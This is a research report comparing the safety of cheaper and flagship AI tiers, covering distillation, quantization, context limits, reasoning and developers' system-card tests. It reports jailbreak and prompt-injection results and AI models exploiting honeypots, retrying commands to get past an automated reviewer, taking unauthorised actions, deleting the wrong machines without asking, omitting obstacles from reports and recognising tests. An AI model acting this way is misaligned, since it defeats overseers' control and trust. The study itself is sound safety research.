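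König and colleagues measured how much weakened refusal passes on. They suppressed the refusal direction in the teacher by varying amounts, had it answer the harmless prompts and trained a student on each set of answers. At the strongest setting, the Qwen teacher complied with 92 of 100 jailbreak prompts and its student with 60. The unaltered teacher and its student had complied with 4 and 6, so the share of the teacher's loss that passed on was

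(60 − 6) / (92 − 4) = 0.61

With Llama, much less of the teacher's unsafe behaviour transferred to the student. When the teacher complied with 45 prompts, the student complied with 5. The student became clearly less safe only when the teacher complied with more than 90.

Both teachers were altered copies of their students. A small commercial model and its flagship usually differ in size, so they can't start from identical weights, and researchers disagree about whether the effect can occur without them. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared starting weights are required. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that they are not, in tests where teachers passed a liking for an animal to students through lists of numbers.

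When teacher and student were the same small Pythia model, 97% of students had a stronger preference for the animal than every control student, with a median increase of 35 percentage points in the probability of naming it. When they were Pythia models of different sizes, 18% of students exceeded every control, and the median increase among those students was 1.9 points. When they came from different model families, 14% did, with a median increase of 2.5 points. Few students would exceed every control by chance, so the effect across models is real but much weaker.

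Tang and colleagues also found that a common way to save storage or computation, keeping only the teacher's most likely tokens at each position, can strengthen the effect. Transfer within one model was strongest with 5 to 30 tokens per position and weaker with the full vocabulary of about 50,000.

These models had at most about a billion weights and a harmless preference, so the figures may not carry over to refusals in larger models. The figures still suggest that an ordinary flagship, which has a low attack success rate and differs in size from its student, is unlikely to pass on much unsafe behaviour through harmless text alone. A developer that distils from a copy with its refusals removed, perhaps to get more direct answers, runs a greater risk.

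### Size by itself

Cheap models are often smaller, whether or not they are distilled, and within one family the smaller model is sometimes clearly less safe. Lee and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights before any extra safety training. Among the three smallest, the share of harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 68% at 0.6 billion weights to 53% at 1.7 billion and 38% at 4 billion. On StrongREJECT, the shares were 66%, 36% and 8%, a wider gap. The smallest model also refused more harmless prompts than the other two, so its lower safety did not come with greater helpfulness.

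The pattern doesn't hold across model families. Before distillation, Gemma-2-2B was the safest of the three students in the multilingual study, ahead of two models four times its size. Afterwards it was the least safe, so a small model can start out safe and still lose that safety easily. Larger students also became less safe. With the same training data, attack success rates rose by 8.4 percentage points for Llama-2-13B, 6.8 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.9 for Qwen3-14B. Zhang and colleagues concluded that model family matters more than size.

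Among the untreated models in the *SafeSteer* study, attack success rates didn't consistently fall as size increased either. They averaged 5.3% for a Llama model with 3 billion weights, 2.9% for a Qwen model with 4 billion, 4.6% for a Qwen model with 7 billion and 3.8% for a Llama model with 8 billion. Lee and colleagues tested an earlier version of the 4-billion-weight Qwen model. The later version, which was tuned to answer without long reasoning, gave harmful answers to 5% of HarmBench requests, compared with 38% for the earlier one. The two teams used different test settings, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, someone who knew only that a cheap tier ran on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights couldn't predict which rate to expect.

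## What shorter context and less reasoning do to safety behaviour

Quantization and distillation change a model's weights, but a provider can also save money by letting the model read less of the conversation or write less reasoning before it answers. A shorter context window can keep the model from seeing a warning sign, but safeguards can also weaken as a conversation grows, so the net effect is unclear. Reasoning seems to help when the developer has trained the model to reason about safety, but some models that learned to reason for other purposes behave worse.

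### What falls out of a short window

A more expensive plan buys more context. OpenAI's pricing page lists "limited memory and context" for the Free plan and "expanded memory and context" for Plus. According to AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan* (2026), ChatGPT's fast models had a context window of 27,000 tokens on Free, 54,000 on Go and Plus, and 128,000 on Pro as of September 2026. A token is about three quarters of a word, so the Free window holds roughly 20,000 words, including the model's own answers.

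Suppose the service's standing instructions take up 3,000 tokens and each exchange, a short question with a longer answer, takes 400. The Free window has room for the last 60 exchanges and the Plus window for the last 127. In the fourth exchange, a user mentions having thought about suicide. In the seventieth, the same user asks for help with a note about who should look after the dog. If the service drops the oldest text first, the mention of suicide is still in the Plus window but no longer in the Free window, where the request about the dog looks ordinary.

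A long paste makes this happen sooner. A 9,000-word document is about 12,000 tokens, which would push 30 exchanges out of the Free window. In March 2026 OpenAI began turning pastes of more than 5,000 characters into attachments, partly to stop them filling the window, but only for Plus, Pro and Business users.

When a chat outgrows the context window, a service can keep its own standing instructions by always placing them at the front, but a user's disclosure in the middle of the chat can be lost unless the service makes a note of it. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes such notes, called safety summaries. A model trained for the purpose records earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT consults the record only when a serious safety concern arises. OpenAI designed the summaries to connect separate conversations, but they could also make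 up for text lost from a short context window.

With these updates, GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses across conversations improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates. The announcement mentions no difference between plans, whereas OpenAI's January and May 2026 improvements to ordinary memory went to Plus and Pro.

### Long conversations and long inputs

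A longer context window isn't automatically safer. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many more messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI later reported that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more difficult conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

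The weakening may occur because a model continues the text in front of it, including its own earlier lapses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 system card* describes mental-health tests built on this idea. Most are very long conversations seeded with bad replies from older models. A short context window would eventually drop such replies, which might return the model to its usual caution, but it could also drop the user's disclosure.

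Experiments with long inputs have given inconsistent results. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, gave four models harmful tasks to carry out with software tools and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding. When the padding was random text placed after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but by half according to its results section. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high throughout.

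Neither shift is clearly a change in safety. GPT-4.1-nano also completed only half as many harmless tasks as before, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of its refusals. Grok refused less but could no longer complete even harmless tasks at 200,000 tokens. The largest changes also came at context lengths well beyond the Free tier's window.

*LongSafety* (2025) cut documents of more than 8,000 words down to various lengths. Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the text got longer. For the other models, how closely the text related to the harmful topic seemed to matter more than length did.

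Direct evidence about short-context tiers is missing. These experiments add text to a prompt, but none compares a model's replies to the same long conversation with a small and a large context window. OpenAI was well placed to make this comparison in mid-2026, because it served GPT-5.5 Instant with a window of 16,000 tokens on Free, 32,000 on Plus and 128,000 on Pro, according to its *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*.

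### Compressing the model's working memory

The advertised context window may also overstate how much of the text the model can still use. For every token, a model stores two lists of numbers at each layer, a key and a value, so that it needn't reprocess the whole conversation for each new word. This KV cache grows with the conversation. To save memory, a provider can evict some entries or store all of them at lower precision, although the user can still read the full conversation.

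#### Which instructions disappear first

*The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) tested five eviction methods on two open models. Each model's system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever runs the service) contained a rule against revealing the instructions, followed by a task. As eviction increased, the models mostly kept doing the task but soon began to reveal their instructions when asked. At the highest levels of eviction they revealed less, because they had lost the text they were supposed to keep secret.

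The eviction methods had discarded more of the rule than of the task. Suppose a 100-token rule comes before a 300-token task and the cache has room for 200 tokens. A method that favours recent text keeps about two thirds of the task and almost none of the rule. Chen, Geh and colleagues proposed keeping the same share of each, which in this example means 50 tokens of the rule and 150 of the task. This reduced the leaks with little loss in task performance. Putting the rule last also helped, but the models then followed the task instructions less well.

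The experiment compressed only the system prompt, so it compared two system instructions with each other and not with the user's words. It therefore doesn't show that system instructions are always lost first.

#### Does eviction weaken refusals?

Evicting tokens from a model's cache made jailbreaks more successful in one study. In *AnchorKV*, Ni and Lao (2026) kept 25% of the tokens in Llama-3.1-8B's cache from a certain layer onwards. The attack success rate rose from 44.0% to 50.6% on one set of jailbreak prompts and from 29.9% to 63.2% on another. They suggest that eviction sometimes discards the tokens that would have made the model refuse.

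Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, found much less damage with plain harmful requests. They put 2,048 tokens of filler before each of 200 requests and kept about 30% of Qwen2.5-3B's cache. The refusal rate fell from 98.0% to 80.5% when measured by searching for refusal phrases, but barely changed (99.0% to 99.5%) when a trained classifier labelled the same replies. A human annotator agreed with the classifier in 53 of the 56 cases where the two methods disagreed. The model was still refusing, but in less standard words. Abbas and colleagues found a similar problem with phrase searches in their quantization tests.

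The phrase count fell just as much when Chen, Zhou and colleagues removed the system prompt, so the loss of safety instructions doesn't explain the change in wording. The classifier did record a small loss on a second set of requests, from 97.0% to 92.5%. Eviction did more harm in Ni and Lao's tests, possibly because jailbreaks are usually closer than plain requests to the line between refusing and answering.

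#### Storing the cache at lower precision

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, rounded the cache but not the weights in eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. They measured the share of each model's original refusals that turned into compliance. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, although a standard measure of how well it predicts text worsened by only 3%. Gemma-2-9B stayed safe down to 3 bits, then lost 91.8% of its refusals at 2. Refusals also collapsed at 2 bits in even the largest model, Qwen-2.5-72B.

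The measure counts only changes from refusal to compliance, so it can't show whether a model also began refusing requests it used to answer. At 2 bits, some models became both more likely to comply with unsafe requests and more likely to refuse safe ones. Yi-9B complied with more than half of the unsafe requests it had previously refused, while its refusal rate on safe requests rose from 2.0% to 85.2%.

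As with weights, the number of bits in a cache is a poor predictor of how many refusals a model loses. In vLLM, a program for serving models, a Qwen model lost 30.3% of its refusals with one 8-bit cache format and 7.1% with another. It lost 0.2% with a simulated cache that used evenly spaced 8-bit values.

The cause seems to be a shared rounding scale. If the most variable part of the cache spans 15 units, 4 bits allow steps of one unit, and a part that varies only between −0.4 and 0.4 rounds to zero everywhere. In some models, refusal depends on information in the less variable parts, and giving each part its own scale restores much of the behaviour. In others, that information is in the most variable parts, so separate scales don't help, and the provider has to keep certain layers at full precision. Xu and colleagues recovered up to 97% of the lost refusals by first diagnosing which kind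 of model they had. The diagnosis took about 35 minutes of GPU time.

### Reasoning before the answer

The first few tokens of a reply largely determine whether a model refuses, so a model that answers immediately has to make that choice at once. A reasoning model can first work out what the user wants and which rule applies. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) reports a benefit from this kind of reasoning in the company's own tests of models trained with deliberative alignment.

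The most direct test of reasoning effort would change only that setting on one model. OpenAI's practice of testing at the lowest reasoning setting in use gives results for only one setting. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 system card* allows a looser comparison between the fast Instant model and the Thinking model, which may also differ in training. The table gives the percentage of answers that broke none of OpenAI's policies in tests of difficult cases.

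| Test | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit activity | 85.3 | 85.6 | 82.7 | 95.3 |
| Hate | 89.7 | 82.4 | 80.2 | 92.3 |
| Harassment | 83.6 | 74.9 | 77.0 | 85.9 |
| Self-harm | 92.5 | 93.7 | 93.8 | 96.3 |
| Mental health | 88.3 | 68.4 | 99.5 | 91.5 |
| Emotional reliance | 94.5 | 78.5 | 93.8 | 95.5 |

Whether the reasoning model did better depended on the version and the subject. In the 5.2 generation, Thinking did better than Instant on five of these six tests. On illicit activity, Instant failed 17.3% of the time and Thinking 4.7%. But Instant was clearly better on mental health. In the 5.1 generation, Instant did better on four of the six, including mental health, where it led by 20 percentage points.

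More computation can also make a fixed model less safe. When Pathmanathan and Huang chose among a student's eight sampled answers by the model's own certainty, instead of by distance from its earlier behaviour, attack success rates rose by a relative 46% to 87%, depending on the test. Choosing at random made almost no difference. The experiment varied the number of answers rather than the length of the reasoning, but it shows that extra computation helps only if it is directed towards safety.

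Training a model to reason can also do harm. Kini and colleagues compared ordinary chat models with versions trained on written reasoning. On prompts likely to draw out toxic language, the average toxicity score rose from 17.7% to 41.9%. It rose even more, from 13.5% to 40.9%, when the system prompt prohibited toxic content. These results are about training, so they don't show that raising the reasoning effort on a finished model has the same effect.

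Safety training for reasoning models has limits in long contexts. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) split harmful goals into fragments that a model had to find and combine. Two safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model handled every explicitly harmful request safely but were less reliable when they had to infer the goal. In a separate test, they also refused 41.2% and 36.4% of harmless requests, compared with 1.6% for the original model.

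### The December 2025 routing change

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, an automatic router sent each message to either a fast model or a reasoning model. In September OpenAI said it would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model regardless of which model the user had chosen. Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the switch was temporary and applied message by message (quoted in Willison, 2025).

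On 11 December 2025, OpenAI announced in its release notes that it was removing automatic switching to reasoning for Free and Go users, who would get GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking from a menu. Its stated reason was "to maximize choice". The notes didn't mention distress, but the change also ended the routing of distressed users on those plans, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* confirmed, drawing on reporting by WIRED. Plus and Pro users kept the router.

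Choosing Thinking by hand is a poor substitute, because someone in a crisis is unlikely to open a menu and pick a different model. Few free users had been using reasoning models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said shortly after launch that the router had raised that share from under 1% to 7%. The Decoder also reported that slow answers had reduced the number of daily users and that reasoning was expensive. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* also called the change a cost-saving measure.

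OpenAI defended the change by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety tests. OpenAI's table supports this if the comparison is with GPT-5.1 Thinking, the previous generation's reasoning model. GPT-5.2 Instant did much better than that model on mental health and emotional reliance, and about the same on self-harm. It is less clear that Free users were as well protected as Plus users, whose messages the router could still send to a reasoning model. GPT-5.2 Thinking failed the self-harm test 3.7% of the time, compared with 6.2% for Instant, though Instant did better on mental health.

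These scores come from deliberately difficult tests, not average use. Neither OpenAI's release note nor the two news reports include data on what happened to Free and Go users in distress before and after the change, so its effect on them is unknown. The change fits the economic prediction that if a protection adds to the cost of each reply, a company will cut it from its cheap tiers first, but a better default model may have made up for some or all of the loss.

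From March 2026, Free and Go users who selected Thinking got GPT-5.4 mini, while Plus and Pro users got the larger GPT-5.4 Thinking and were switched to mini only after reaching their usage limit.

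## What developers' own tests show across a product family

A developer can give every model in its product family the same test, and the results often don't follow price. In OpenAI's July 2026 tests of GPT-5.6, the cheapest model overwrote users' work more often than the flagship, refused forbidden requests about as well, and did better in simulated conversations about self-harm. Anthropic's results are also mixed. But developers test their cheapest models less thoroughly than their flagships, and the law does little to change that.

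### Three GPT-5.6 models on the same tests

OpenAI released Sol, Terra and Luna together, so age differences don't distort the comparison. The table shows the percentage of cases each model handled acceptably, except in the last row, which shows a score on a 100-point scale.

| Test | Sol (flagship) | Terra (cheaper) | Luna (cheapest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illegal acts | 93.4 | 95.2 | 94.0 |
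| Sexual content | 94.8 | 96.6 | 94.4 |
| Gore | 70.8 | 60.0 | 58.5 |
| Avoiding overwrites of user data | 83 | 81 | 73 |
| Finishing the task without overwriting data | 44 | 37 | 32 |
| Prompt injection in search and function calls | 91.0 | 94.6 | 89.7 |
| Simulated self-harm conversations | 85.6 | 94.7 | 90.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 60.5 | 57.7 | 55.7 |

OpenAI tests eight categories of disallowed content. Terra did better than Sol in seven, and Luna did better than Sol in six, but outside the gore category, every gap between Sol and a cheaper model was under two percentage points. The gore category covers only graphic descriptions and images. Help with violence is a separate category, in which all three models scored about the same.

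The overwriting test gives a model a difficult task in a workspace where testers have planted a user's changes and data. Luna failed to protect them 27% of the time and Sol 17%. OpenAI observes that its larger models are better at finishing complex tasks while avoiding conflicts with the user's changes. That makes sense, because keeping track of what was there before it started is part of a model doing the job competently. Asking the user before making a financial transaction is a simpler rule, and all three models followed it at least 98% of the time.

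All three GPT-5.6 models did worse at avoiding overwrites than the older GPT-5.5, which scored 88%. OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be cautious. For GPT-5.6, it tried to train caution into the models instead so they could work more independently.

The prompt-injection row covers attacks hidden in search results and in the output of other software. Terra resisted these best. All three models scored at least 99.9% on an easier set of attacks, which were hidden in material from connected services.

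Sol, the flagship, did worst relative to Terra and Luna in the self-harm test. In this test, a simulated user talks to the model at length and adapts to its replies, trying to get one that breaks OpenAI's policy. Of Sol's messages, 14.4% broke the policy, compared with 5.3% of Terra's and 9.5% of Luna's. The rate for an older flagship, GPT-5.4 Thinking, was 2.3%. OpenAI doesn't explain why Sol did worse.

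### How large a gap has to be

OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts behind these scores, but it can sometimes be worked out from the scores. Every gore score in the July table, including those of four older models, matches a whole number of prompts out of 65. Sol's 70.8% would be 46 prompts, Terra's 60.0% would be 39, and Luna's 58.5% would be 38. The extremism scores likewise fit 53 prompts, with Sol passing 51 and Terra and Luna passing 52 each.

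If there were 65 gore prompts, Luna failed only eight more than Sol. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in seven. The evidence that Luna is worse than GPT-5.5 is much stronger. GPT-5.5 passed 52 prompts, 14 more than Luna, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. The whole GPT-5.6 family therefore probably got worse on gore, as OpenAI acknowledges, but the order of its three models is uncertain.

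By the same arithmetic, OpenAI would need about 130 tasks per model to be reasonably confident that the ten-point gap in overwriting between Sol and Luna was real. For the 1.3-point gap in prompt injection, it would need about 4,000. The self-harm result is harder to judge because the score counts messages, and messages from the same conversation are not independent. A single conversation that goes wrong can produce several failures.

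OpenAI could get a clearer answer from its existing data. If all three models were tested on the same prompts, counting the prompts on which one failed and another passed would be a more sensitive comparison than comparing totals. OpenAI runs significance tests on some results, but these compare a new model with its predecessor, not one tier with another.

### The versions in free and paid chat

In its August tests, OpenAI compared the new Sol, which paying users get in ordinary chat, with the new Luna, which Free and Go users get. It ran both models at the lowest reasoning setting, the one most people use.

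Luna did as well as Sol on most disallowed content and better on some. In OpenAI's tests, Luna scored 86.5% on gore and Sol 76.5%, a reversal of the July order. Luna also led on sexual content, 97.4% to 91.4%. Six tests of how the models treat teenagers, on subjects such as eating disorders and dangerous challenges, showed no gap larger than 1.3 points. In simulated self-harm conversations, Luna scored 91.1% and Sol 90.1%. Both scored below the model they replaced (96.7%), though OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses when it tried Sol with real users.

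Sol and Luna differed most clearly in health advice. Sol scored 54.0 and Luna 44.1 on HealthBench Professional, which tests whether a model answers clinicians' questions well and safely. The gap was only 1.7 points on the older HealthBench, which covers health questions more broadly. OpenAI considers the Professional version more informative because the older test no longer separates strong models well.

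Less reasoning may have widened the gap, which was only 4.8 points on the Professional test in July. Both models had also changed by August, so the reasoning setting isn't the only possible cause. Luna still improved on the 38.4 scored by an earlier version of the model it replaced. The upgrade helped free users, though less than it helped paying users.

Factual accuracy shows a similar pattern. Sol made about 60% fewer factual errors than the previous model on each of OpenAI's three sets of difficult prompts. Luna matched that on medical, legal and financial questions, but made about 30% fewer errors on the other two sets. On those two sets, for every 100 errors the previous model made, Sol made about 40 and Luna about 70, or about 75% more than Sol.

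Judged only by the system card's disallowed-content tables, the free model appeared at least as safe. A separate table in the same card measures answers to difficult medical questions, and the free model did worse there.

### Jailbreaks and the GPT-6 family

The next generation has a wider range of prices. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, developers pay $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship, and $0.10 for GPT-6 Luna. The price of GPT-6 Sol is between the two.

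OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an appendix on the two cheaper models, Sol and Luna. Its jailbreak table, unusually, gives margins of error. The figures below are the percentage of attacks each model resisted. The 95% confidence intervals extend at most 4.7 points either side for Sol and Luna, and 3.1 points for Astra.

| Type of request | Astra | Sol | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
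| Biology, high risk | 97.3 | 85.8 | 73.8 |
| Biology, severe | 98.2 | 81.3 | 73.0 |
| Violence, moderate | 94.7 | 89.5 | 77.0 |
| Violence, severe | 98.3 | 90.5 | 89.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 91.5 | 79.8 | 87.5 |

These results are the best evidence from any developer that a cheaper tier can have a weaker model-level safeguard. On high-risk biology, 26.2% of attacks succeeded against Luna and 2.7% against Astra, and the intervals are far apart. Cheaper models resisted a smaller share of attacks in four of the five rows, although the difference between Sol and Luna on severe violence is too small to show which is more resistant. On cybersecurity, Luna resisted more attacks than the more expensive Sol.

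OpenAI points out that some of Luna's resistance may come from refusing too much in general. If so, the table overstates how well Luna recognises harm.

The table doesn't show how often real attackers would succeed, because OpenAI had other AI models write the attacks to defeat its earlier models and left out the classifiers that protect the finished products. GPT-6 Luna did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an older and more expensive flagship that resisted only 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts. The way OpenAI chose the attacks put Sol at a disadvantage and explains its low score.

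The gap nearly disappears when requests don't use jailbreaks. In a separate refusal test, Astra and Sol responded safely to 99.8% of severe biology prompts, and Luna to 98.5%. Luna wrongly refused 4.2% of harmless biology questions, compared with 3.6% for Sol and 2.2% for Astra. Jailbreaks may expose a weakness that ordinary requests don't. This would be similar to the quantization experiments, where behaviour changed mostly in cases near the line between refusing and answering.

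How much the weakness matters depends on what a successful attacker could do with the model. Luna is much less useful for hacking. When tested on writing working exploits for recently disclosed software flaws, Astra succeeded 31.5% of the time, Sol 5.5% and Luna never. The difference in biology is smaller. On questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, Luna scored 49.1% and Sol 50.6%, both well above the 31% that OpenAI uses as one sign of high risk. Luna was further behind on other biology tests, but its lower capability in biology doesn't fully make up for its weaker resistance to attacks.

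The cheaper models also improved on health. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna both scored 60.8 on HealthBench Professional, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra scored 64.7. These scores don't measure Luna's performance at its lowest reasoning setting, where the August gap appeared.

### Staying within limits

When a model works on a computer for a long time, it may break rules to finish its task. The cheaper model did better on several tests of this.

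One test gave models hard hacking exercises and planted a honeypot, a tempting target that had nothing to do with the legitimate solution. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to exploit it in 59.6% of cases and succeeded in 53.0%. GPT-5.6 Luna tried in 19.7% and succeeded in 9.9%. Luna's lower ability explains part of the difference in success rates, since only half of its attempts worked, compared with about nine in ten of Sol's. Luna also tried much less often, possibly because it didn't notice the opportunity. None of the GPT-6 models tried to exploit the honeypot.

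Another test measured how models reacted when an automated reviewer blocked one of their commands. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 7.3% of runs and GPT-5.6 Luna in 4.3%, mostly by sending nearly the same command again. In the GPT-6 family, however, Luna made some attempts, none of which succeeded, and OpenAI recorded none by Sol or Astra.

In a third test, a model could come across a message board apparently used by other AI agents. In runs where it found the board, GPT-6 Sol wrote to the other agents 26% of the time and took a specified unauthorised action 11% of the time. Astra wrote to them in 27% of the runs where it found the board but took no unauthorised action. Luna did neither, though it found the board in only 76% of runs, compared with at least 96% for the other models.

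For an employer choosing which model to run on its computers, these results point in the opposite direction from those on overwriting. Luna was more likely to damage a user's files by accident but usually less likely to break a rule on purpose. A single score for "staying within instructions" would average these two results.

### Anthropic's record

Anthropic sells its Claude models in several classes. Haiku is the cheapest, followed by Sonnet, Opus and Mythos. The company tests each new model for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users or taking risky actions on its own initiative.

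In October 2025, Anthropic reported that Haiku 4.5 showed less misaligned behaviour than the more expensive Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5 describes a broad set of evaluations, which also covered the model's tendency to cheat on tests and its potential to help someone make dangerous weapons.

Sonnet 5 fits the opposite pattern. Anthropic found it better aligned than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, on most measures, but less aligned than recent Opus and Mythos models. It also had small setbacks. It was slightly easier to mislead by writing the start of its reply for it, a trick similar to Kaya's forced start. In cybersecurity tests of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, it refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

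The order changes again at the top of the range, where Opus 5 scored better than the more expensive Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties. Mythos 5 had been roughly comparable in behaviour to Opus 4.8, an older and cheaper model. On resistance to prompt injection, however, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a test by Gray Swan, an outside security firm.

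Release dates explain some of this. Haiku 4.5 came out after the two models it beat, and Opus 5 came out after Mythos 5, so both could have benefited from newer safety training. Comparisons between Claude classes, unlike the GPT-5.6 comparison, therefore reflect differences in release date as well as price.

A model's age can also affect buyers. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, noted that Anthropic took almost a year to replace Haiku 4.5. The more expensive classes received several updates in that time. A cheap tier can start out ahead on safety and fall behind simply because the developer updates it less often.

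Claude Haiku 5.5 replaced the previous model in Anthropic's cheapest tier in October 2026. It costs about 75% less to run on average, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026), and is much better at resisting prompt injection, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). These improvements over the previous model don't show how Haiku 5.5 compares with the more expensive models of its own generation.

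Haiku 5.5 is a cheap model, but Willison found that users can lower its reasoning effort but not turn reasoning off. Up to 100,000 tokens, it costs developers the same per token as GPT-6 Luna.

### Tests that leave out the cheap model

OpenAI ran deliberately difficult benchmarks on all three GPT-5.6 models, so the results can't predict how often something goes wrong in normal use. Its deployment simulations, which replay past conversations, are designed to predict that, but in July they covered only Sol. OpenAI forecast about 8.6 violations of its harassment policy per 100,000 replies from Sol. It also expected Sol to be about 30% less likely than GPT-5.5 to misrepresent how much work it had completed.

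In a similar simulation using coding work done inside OpenAI, Sol took seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, although the rate was still low. In one of the examples OpenAI found while monitoring real internal use, a user allowed Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it chose three others and ran a destructive clean-up on them without asking. Luna did worse than Sol on the overwriting benchmark, so a forecast of this kind would have been at least as useful for Luna.

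OpenAI also studied how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning, but in July it published those results only for Sol. In September it left GPT-6 Luna out of a related test of how well a model can control what its written reasoning reveals, and said it had done the same in earlier system cards. Outsiders therefore have little evidence on whether reading the cheapest model's reasoning is a good way to supervise it.

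Rare failures can take a lot of testing to detect. In the simulation for GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI's monitor flagged 42 serious problems with GPT-6 Sol (0.083%) and 66 with GPT-5.6 Sol (0.131%) over 50,319 coding tasks. If Luna's true rate were double GPT-6 Sol's, OpenAI would need about 28,000 tasks from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A benchmark with a few hundred tasks would almost certainly miss it.

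OpenAI didn't run its hardest biology tests on GPT-6 Luna because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the easier ones. A model that can't do the easier steps towards a biological weapon is unlikely to manage the harder ones. This reason for testing cheap models less doesn't apply to deleting files or misreporting work, which don't require exceptional ability.

Outside testing is uneven too. Four private organisations tried to jailbreak Astra with its safeguards in place, and SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, tested whether the safeguards blocked dangerous requests without blocking harmless ones. The appendix on Sol and Luna contains no equivalent outside tests.

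Coverage has improved in some places. OpenAI gave GPT-6.1 Terra a separate report in October, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes the honeypot test and tests of harmful requests to a model that can act on a computer. OpenAI's October report on the new versions of Sol and Luna lists neither. That may be because OpenAI expects people to use these versions mainly for chat.

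OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers Astra and Sol, the models that got the November upgrade. Free users stayed on the older GPT-6 Luna, so the lack of a Luna column does not mean that a new model was released untested. The upgrade did not improve safety in every respect. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI found that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI also found that the new models had become easier to jailbreak, so it adjusted how they handle high-risk requests.

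### What a developer can learn from testing itself

A developer has advantages over outsiders who can test only the finished product. It can turn off the filters, set the reasoning effort, read the model's reasoning, test thousands of real conversations, and compare models before customers use them. Developers also publish unflattering results. For example, Sol's poor self-harm score and the evidence of Luna's weakness against jailbreaks come from OpenAI's own tables.

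The developer chooses the tests, the graders and which results to publish. Some of OpenAI's test prompts come from conversations in which its earlier models did badly, so they are useful for measuring progress on known problems but less useful for finding a new problem that only a small model has. AI models grade many of the answers, so a tier whose mistakes are harder for the grader to detect will look safer.

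Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. In the coding simulation, GPT-6 Sol's reasoning showed signs that it recognised the test in 4.76% of tasks, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.83% for Astra. When OpenAI removed every task where any of the three showed such signs, GPT-6 Sol still had about 37% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the difference doesn't seem to depend on tasks where a model openly mentioned being tested. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. If more capable models do this more often, tests will overstate the safety of flagships more than that of cheaper tiers.

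Ordinary mistakes happen too. OpenAI had to correct Astra's health scores 19 days after publishing them because it had configured the test wrongly.

An outside check found a more serious problem with the GPT-6.2 flagship. SecureBio tested an early version with its system-level biology classifiers switched off and found that it rarely refused to help evade the screening meant to catch orders for dangerous biological materials (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused these requests throughout.

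This happened to OpenAI's most expensive model less than three weeks before release, so a high price doesn't guarantee a sound model-level safeguard. If a cheaper model had the same gap, its developer would have to find it alone, because cheaper models lack outside testing.

### What the law requires for cheaper versions

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. That total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model. The definition does not mention price, distillation or quantization.

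On a plain reading, the law treats the different kinds of cheap model differently:

- A small model trained from scratch on a larger model's answers may fall below the threshold, because the law doesn't tell the developer to add the operations that went into training the teacher.
- A quantized copy comes from a model that may already be over the threshold, but the developer owes a new report only if rounding the weights counts as a substantial modification, which the law doesn't define.
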